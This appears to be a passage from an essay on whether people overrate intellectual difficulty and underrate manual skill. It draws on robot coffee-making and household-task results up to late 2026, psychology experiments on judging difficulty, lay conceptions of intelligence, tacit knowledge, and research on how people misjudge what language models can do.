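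Low variation in a skill is also a questionable proxy for a long evolutionary history, because it may reflect universal practice instead. Nearly all adults in rich countries can read because schools teach everyone, although writing is only about 5,000 years old. People also differ enormously in gymnastics, which consists of movement, an ability that evolved long ago. The low variation in making tea probably reflects both practice and evolution.

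### Robots at the end of 2026

Robots have improved quickly, especially where people can control the surroundings. Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs, at human speed and with a claimed reliability of 99 percent. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which usually give robots trouble because the cables twist and sag. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a machine from the French company Gobano Robotics folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours. It succeeded 99.5 percent of the time and handled 68 percent as many towels as a human worker would have.

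These results make "difficult or impossible" seem out of date, but they don't show that robots have the general competence of a one-year-old. The laundry robot only took white towels from a heap and folded them. Rivière and Denain observe that companies can design a warehouse around its robots, while a home changes constantly and its owner won't want to retrain a robot after buying new pans. In February 2026 they found that most demonstrations didn't show whether a robot could handle new objects or places. The main exceptions among household tasks were folding laundry and tidying, which robots had done in unfamiliar homes. Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people.

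Robots have since improved at handling unfamiliar places. According to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026), Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and a robot using it then succeeded 91 percent of the time in real interiors that were new to it.

### Coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen

Vending machines have made coffee for decades, and nobody calls them intelligent. Their designers removed the variation from the task. The cup always drops into the same place, and the machine never has to search for water or milk. Making coffee is easy for a machine under these conditions, so the difficulty of making it in a kitchen must lie mostly in dealing with the variation there.

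Wozniak's coffee test brings those things back by having a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. According to Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, Wozniak predicted in 2007 that robots would never pass. Gunz also gives a stricter version, in which the robot must make coffee without mistakes in three unfamiliar places, each as complex as an ordinary home. Gunz reports a median expert forecast of 2034 for passing it, but doesn't identify the survey.

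The ban on mistakes is strict. In Land's study of people making tea, one person put too much water in the kettle and another went to the wrong fridge for the milk, so both might have failed a tea-making test with the same ban.

A robot arm at the University of Edinburgh has done several parts of the task. The university's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025) describes it preparing coffee in a busy kitchen. According to The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges*, the arm takes a spoken request, looks for a mug, and works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. It then measures and mixes the ingredients. The arm does much more than a vending machine, but it does not have to enter a stranger's house and find the kitchen.

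Other robots have made coffee in demonstrations. TechSpot describes Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, filling an espresso machine's filter holder and pressing down the grounds in a California kitchen. It is hard to tell from such a demonstration how the robot would handle a different machine.

Simulated kitchens allow researchers to repeat a task many times. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 50 attempts at each task by a robot-control model that had learned partly from video:

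| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Switching on an electric kettle | 90% |
| Boiling a kettle | 50% |
| Setting up a mug at the coffee machine | 44% |
| Preparing coffee | 22% |

The longer routines had lower success rates than some of the single actions inside them, partly because a longer task has more chances to fail. But setting up the mug, a step most people would hardly think to mention, was hard even as a separate task.

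Results depend heavily on the system. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) used Google's general language model Gemini 3.7 Flash to control a simulated robot, without training it on the simulated kitchens. The model succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts at three coffee tasks, and never set up the mug or pressed the machine's button.

*Auriga Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a system that did much better in unfamiliar simulated kitchens, also without practising the tasks. It completed every single-step task in at least three of five attempts. It failed four longer tasks every time, including making iced lemonade and packing identical lunches. Preparing coffee wasn't one of the four, so the robot must have managed it at least once.

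Cooking had the widest gap between demonstrations and the full task in Rivière and Denain's review. Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta. Edwards (2026) reports in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* that in December a humanoid made a burger from start to finish in one continuous take and then cleaned up. Tau Robotics showed the video at four times normal speed. One burger in one kitchen doesn't show how well the robot would work elsewhere. No robot is known to have passed either version of the coffee test by early December 2026.

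Companies are collecting examples for robots to learn from. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who controls a robot like a puppeteer and can spend eight hours a day making it pour the same cup of coffee.

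## Whether people overrate intellectual difficulty

Testing whether people misjudge difficulty requires a standard of difficulty that doesn't depend on their own ratings. A company that pays someone to pour the same cup of coffee for eight hours a day knows that pouring is hard to automate, but that doesn't mean anyone has misjudged how hard pouring is for people.

### Choosing a standard

Failure rates, learning time and the amount of computation a task needs are all reasonable standards of difficulty, but they can rank the same tasks differently. Multiplying two four-digit numbers mentally is much harder than walking across a room by failure rate, since most adults who try it get the answer wrong and hardly any fail to cross a room. But walking is harder by computation, because the school method of multiplication needs only sixteen single-digit multiplications and some adding, which a pocket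 calculator does easily, whereas engineers spent decades getting robots to walk. Either task could be harder by learning time. Karen Adolph and her colleagues filmed toddlers at play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, while schoolchildren practise arithmetic for years but only for a small part of the day.

Failure rates also don't capture everything people mean by difficulty. Potts, Pastel and Rosenbaum (2017), in *How are cognitive and physical difficulty compared?*, contrast rolling a huge boulder up a hill with pitching a penny into a tiny, distant hole. Both might be equally likely to fail, but rolling the boulder is surely harder. Rosenbaum and Bui (2019), in *Does task sustainability provide a unified measure of subjective task difficulty?*, call such measures ad hoc. They suspect that something more general underlies them, because people can compare the difficulty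 of very different tasks.

The standards agree better when the tasks are of one type. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people did an easy or a difficult version of twelve kinds of mental task, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. They reported more effort on the difficult version of every task, and took longer over it in all but one. But the claim that people misjudge difficulty is about comparisons between different types of task, such as a sum and a walk, where the standards agree less.

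A good test might be to ask people what share of adults could do each of a hundred tasks, half mental and half manual, after ten hours of teaching. Researchers would then teach the tasks to a random group of adults and count how many succeeded at each. No known published study has done anything like this, so whether people generally overrate intellectual difficulty is an open question. The direct evidence comes from much narrower experiments.

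### Memorising digits or squeezing through a door

Potts and colleagues asked 72 people, mostly students, to choose between carrying a child's beach bucket to a far table and counting aloud to 8, 12, 16 or 20. People chose the bucket less often when they had to lean over to reach it, and more often when the alternative was a longer count. Adding up to seven pounds of pennies to the bucket made no detectable difference. The tasks' perceived duration explained the choices better than their actual duration. People can evidently compare mental and physical tasks in a fairly orderly way, but almost nobody fails at either of these tasks, so the choices can't show whether anyone misjudged them.

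In *Towards a common code for difficulty*, Feghhi, Franchak and Rosenbaum (2021) used tasks that people could fail. They offered 42 students pairs of routes and told them to take whichever seemed easier. On each route the student memorised six, seven or eight digits, carried an empty box through a doorway and recited the digits on the other side. One doorway was 70 cm wide. The experimenters adjusted the other until the student bumped its edge in about half of the practice trials. Each bump rang a bell, and anyone who rang it or got a digit wrong had to repeat the trial.

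On average, the students treated the narrow doorway as equivalent to memorising 0.95 extra digits. The experimenters then assigned the same routes to 44 other students, who had no choice, and recorded how often they failed. In three of the pairings, the narrow door came with the shorter list:

| Choice offered | Chose narrow door | Failures, wide door | Failures, narrow door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide with 7 digits, or narrow with 6 | 51% | 19% | 38% |
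| Wide with 8 digits, or narrow with 7 | 55% | 35% | 48% |
| Wide with 8 digits, or narrow with 6 | 77% | 35% | 38% |

When the choice was between seven digits and six, the students split evenly, although the narrow door led to twice as many failures. When it was between eight and six, they chose the narrow door more than three-quarters of the time, although the failure rates were nearly equal. So the students gave the extra digits more weight, relative to the doorway, than the failures justified, as the misjudgement claim predicts.

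Feghhi and colleagues conclude instead that the students' choices reflected their actual abilities, because the failure rates were about the same with and without a choice. The similar rates show that students who picked a route did no better on it than students who had to take it, but not that students picked the route with fewer failures.

The table can also be explained without assuming that the students misjudged the difficulty. Each had made twenty practice passes through a doorway, so they had a fair idea of how often they would hit it. They may have minded the bell less than learning another digit. Feghhi and colleagues accept that people avoid things other than errors, and that some errors are worse than others, as slipping off a cliff is worse than slipping off a stone in the garden. Learning an eighth digit also takes little intellectual ability.

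The evidence is clearer that people can underrate a physical skill. In 2018 the psychologists Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien reported that the more often people watched a video of someone performing a skill, the more confident they became that they could do it too, but they got no better at throwing darts or doing the moonwalk. They learned from watching which steps to take, but not how the steps felt. People who held juggling pins after watching a juggler became less sure that they had learned anything. The same illusion appeared with an online game, so it isn't limited to manual work.

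It looks doubtful that people see mental work as challenging and physical work as not, which is a simpler version of the misjudgement claim. *Subjective (dis)utility of effort* maps a range of tasks using judgements from 77 people. One dimension of the map ran from tedious to challenging, and another from physical to mental. If people equated "mental" with "challenging", these two dimensions should have merged.

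### Everyday ideas of intelligence

People may rank tasks by type when they judge intelligence, even if they judge difficulty well. In research published in 1981, Robert Sternberg and three colleagues asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for a train to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Psychologists and laypeople then rated the behaviours, according to Sternberg's earlier report on the same work, *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980). The two groups largely agreed on what an intelligent person is like, and laypeople used their idea of one to judge fictitious people from written descriptions.

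Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, summarises the laypeople's ratings as three clusters:

- practical problem-solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem;
- verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well;
- social competence, such as admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are.

This ideal isn't purely academic, because admitting a mistake doesn't take much schooling. But the word "practical" is a little misleading, since the examples concern reasoning about problems rather than making or mending anything. The occupational groups in Sternberg's 1985 study were also all professors. He asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics about intelligence in their own fields, and members of the public about intelligence in general. Cabinetmakers asked about an ideally intelligent cabinetmaker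 might have given a different list.

*Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* (Coane, Cipollini and colleagues, 2023) reports what 402 Americans, with an average age of 23, said "being intelligent" meant to them. Knowledge came up in 49 percent of the answers and mastery, meaning depth of ability or expertise, in 29 percent. About 30 percent described intelligence as having several forms or components, and some of them mentioned bodily or artistic kinds. Mastery could include a carpenter's skill as well as a historian's, but the typical answers were about understanding and knowing a lot about different subjects.

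Bodily skill seems to matter less when people estimate their own IQ. Furnham, Tang and colleagues (2002), in *Estimates of Ten Multiple Intelligences*, found that people's overall estimates depended mostly on how they rated their logical, verbal, existential and spatial intelligence. That looks like ranking by type, but it may also be accurate, since IQ tests don't measure skills like dancing.

These ideas also vary between cultures. Coane and colleagues cite research in which rural African communities prioritized the practical and social abilities needed for routine tasks, and Sternberg and Kaufman note in *Human Abilities* that other cultures don't always share the Western emphasis on mental speed. If the low standing of household work resulted directly from how human attention works, we would expect less variation. But none of these surveys asked how hard anything was, so they are evidence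 about how people use the word "intelligent" rather than whether they misjudge difficulty.

### Skills that people don't notice

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed the best-known explanation of why people might underrate everyday action. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". He thought we pay conscious attention mainly when some other mental process starts to fail. We therefore notice simple processes that work badly more than complicated ones that work well, and can't trust our offhand judgements about which of our abilities are simple.

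The tea-makers who checked the kettle without knowing it are a good example. There is also some experimental evidence that fluency distorts judgements of difficulty. In 1999 Pamela Hinds reported that experienced mobile phone users underestimated how long beginners would take over a task on the phone, and that their predictions were worse than those of moderately experienced users. Adults who have made tea for thirty years may also underestimate how long a child's first attempt will take.

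However, Minsky's explanation doesn't divide tasks by type. Ordinary conversation is as effortless as walking, and few English speakers could say why they put "big" before "red" in "the big red kettle". Yet people treat language as a sign of intelligence. A grandmaster's best moves can also come to mind without effort. If people underrated everything they do effortlessly, they would underrate talking as well as tea-making, and grandmasters would underrate chess.

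We can check how well AI researchers judged difficulty by comparing their forecasts with what happened. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT planned to have students build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Chess took 39 years, and computers recognised objects in photographs poorly until about 2012. Both forecasts were too optimistic, so the researchers didn't overrate the difficulty of chess, but they underrated that of vision by a much larger factor. Two forecasts are too few to establish a pattern. Still, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes the assumption that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" as a fallacy that has influenced AI since its beginning, and attributes to Simon the view that a theory of cognition could ignore unconscious perception.

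The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had described a related kind of ignorance in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." We can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering towards the side they are falling to, in curves that depend on their speed. Few know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner much. Schaal notes that the economist David Autor later named this "Polanyi's paradox" and argued that it strongly affects which jobs computers can take over.

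People can know that a skill is hard even if they can't explain how they do it. A violinist may have no idea how she controls her bow and still know how long it took her to learn. Tacit knowledge probably leads people to underrate a skill only when they have also forgotten learning it, as everybody has with walking.

People also tend to think they can explain more than they can. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. After having to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They suggested that people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how it works.

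The illusion of explanatory depth was far stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts, stories or procedures. Making tea is a procedure, and most people really can list its steps. The illusion is more likely to affect what they think happens inside each step. They may think they understand how they grasp a cup, for example, without ever having tried to describe it. The illusion also concerns how well people think they understand something, not how hard they think it is. Someone who discovers that she can't explain a zip doesn't necessarily decide that doing up a coat is difficult.

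### Rare abilities and respected jobs

Another possible reason making tea looks trivial is that nearly everybody can do it. The psychologist John Nicholls found that by about age seven, children understand that a task few other children can do is harder, and takes more ability, than one most can do. This is a good way to judge difficulty if difficulty means the chance of failing. But the fact that nobody fails at a task doesn't show that it has few parts or needs little computation.

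A habit like this could produce both halves of the misjudgement claim without any prejudice against manual work. People are impressed when someone recites a chess game because few can do it, and they would presumably be just as impressed by someone juggling seven balls. But the habit doesn't explain why a skilled joiner would get less credit for intelligence than a moderately good mathematician, because few people can make a good staircase either.

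The social standing of schooling and jobs is a more likely explanation there. An article in Education Week (2004) criticizes "narrow definitions of knowledge that separate hand from brain" and cites the education scholar Theodore Lewis, who says that people don't regard vocational knowledge as valid school knowledge. If schools reward essays and algebra most, pupils could easily come to think that intelligence is for those things.

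*Blue-Collar Brilliance*, Mike Rose's essay in The American Scholar about his mother's work as a waitress, describes what such definitions leave out. His mother, Rosie, served seven to nine tables of two to six customers each, so she might have had to keep track of up to 54 people's orders at once, and the orders kept changing. She invented ways to remember who ordered what, knew roughly how long each dish took to cook, and grouped her errands so that no trip was wasted. The essay makes a good case that the work is complex, but one son's admiring account can't show how complex most people would consider it.

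Status is hard to separate from everything that goes with it. *Children's social evaluations of occupations involving physical vs. intellectual labor* (2026) contrasts jobs within a single field, such as the builder and the architect of a house. This is better than comparing a builder with a lawyer, but architects also have more schooling than builders and usually more money. A cleaner test would describe the same task to everyone and change only the pay or qualifications of the person doing it.

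The history of calculation comes close to that test. The historian Lorraine Daston has argued that calculation stopped being regarded as a sign of intelligence around 1800. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work of producing mathematical tables so finely that poorly educated people could do most of it by adding and subtracting. Arithmetic was still mental work, but respectable people now thought of it as drudgery. But Prony had also made each worker's share of the job much simpler, so we can't attribute the change to status alone.

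People also do not always value the mental part of a job more than the labour. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) describe how much adults and children prize creativity and originals, but they study when and why adults value labour over ideas.

### Confidence in one's own answers

In quizzes, people tend to be too confident about hard questions and not confident enough about easy ones. Psychologists call this the *hard–easy effect*, which sounds like the misjudgement claim but is quite different. For example, someone might on average give herself a 75 percent chance of being right in a quiz where she gets 60 percent right, and an 85 percent chance in one where she gets 95 percent right.

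The effect concerns a person's confidence in her own answers, usually to questions of a single type, so it can't show that she overrates chess compared with carpentry. If anything, overconfidence on hard questions means that people underrate how likely they are to fail at difficult intellectual tasks. Some psychologists, including Peter Juslin, have argued that much of the effect is a statistical artefact.

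### When a machine does it

People sometimes stop counting an ability as intelligent once a machine has it, which is known as the *AI effect*. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, saw this happen repeatedly as programs learned to play games and recognise speech. The usual slogan is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler said his words had been about intelligence rather than AI.

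This change of mind can be a correction. People who thought chess required general intelligence had to give up that belief when Deep Blue won at chess and could do nothing else. But they would be making a new error if they concluded that chess takes little intelligence in *people*, because people can't play it the way Deep Blue did.

Motives also matter, since some people may want to keep a special place for human beings. In a 2023 experiment by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, people assigned to read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than did people who read about something unrelated. The experiment was about humanity rather than intelligence, but it shows that news about machines can shift people's criteria. To find out whether such a shift is a correction, researchers could ask people in advance which feats would count as intelligent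 and why, then check whether they still accepted those reasons after a machine succeeded.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people who saw a language model get one question right or wrong and then judged how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways that a program could predict, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, probably because its good answers had encouraged them to trust it on too many other questions.

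In 2024, the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people wrongly expected AI to struggle with the same problems people do. They therefore read too much into its successes on problems people find hard and its failures on problems people find easy. That expectation would be reasonable for another person, because someone who solves hard sums can nearly always do easy ones. It works much less well for a language model that adds three-digit numbers perfectly but can't reliably count the zeros in a picture.
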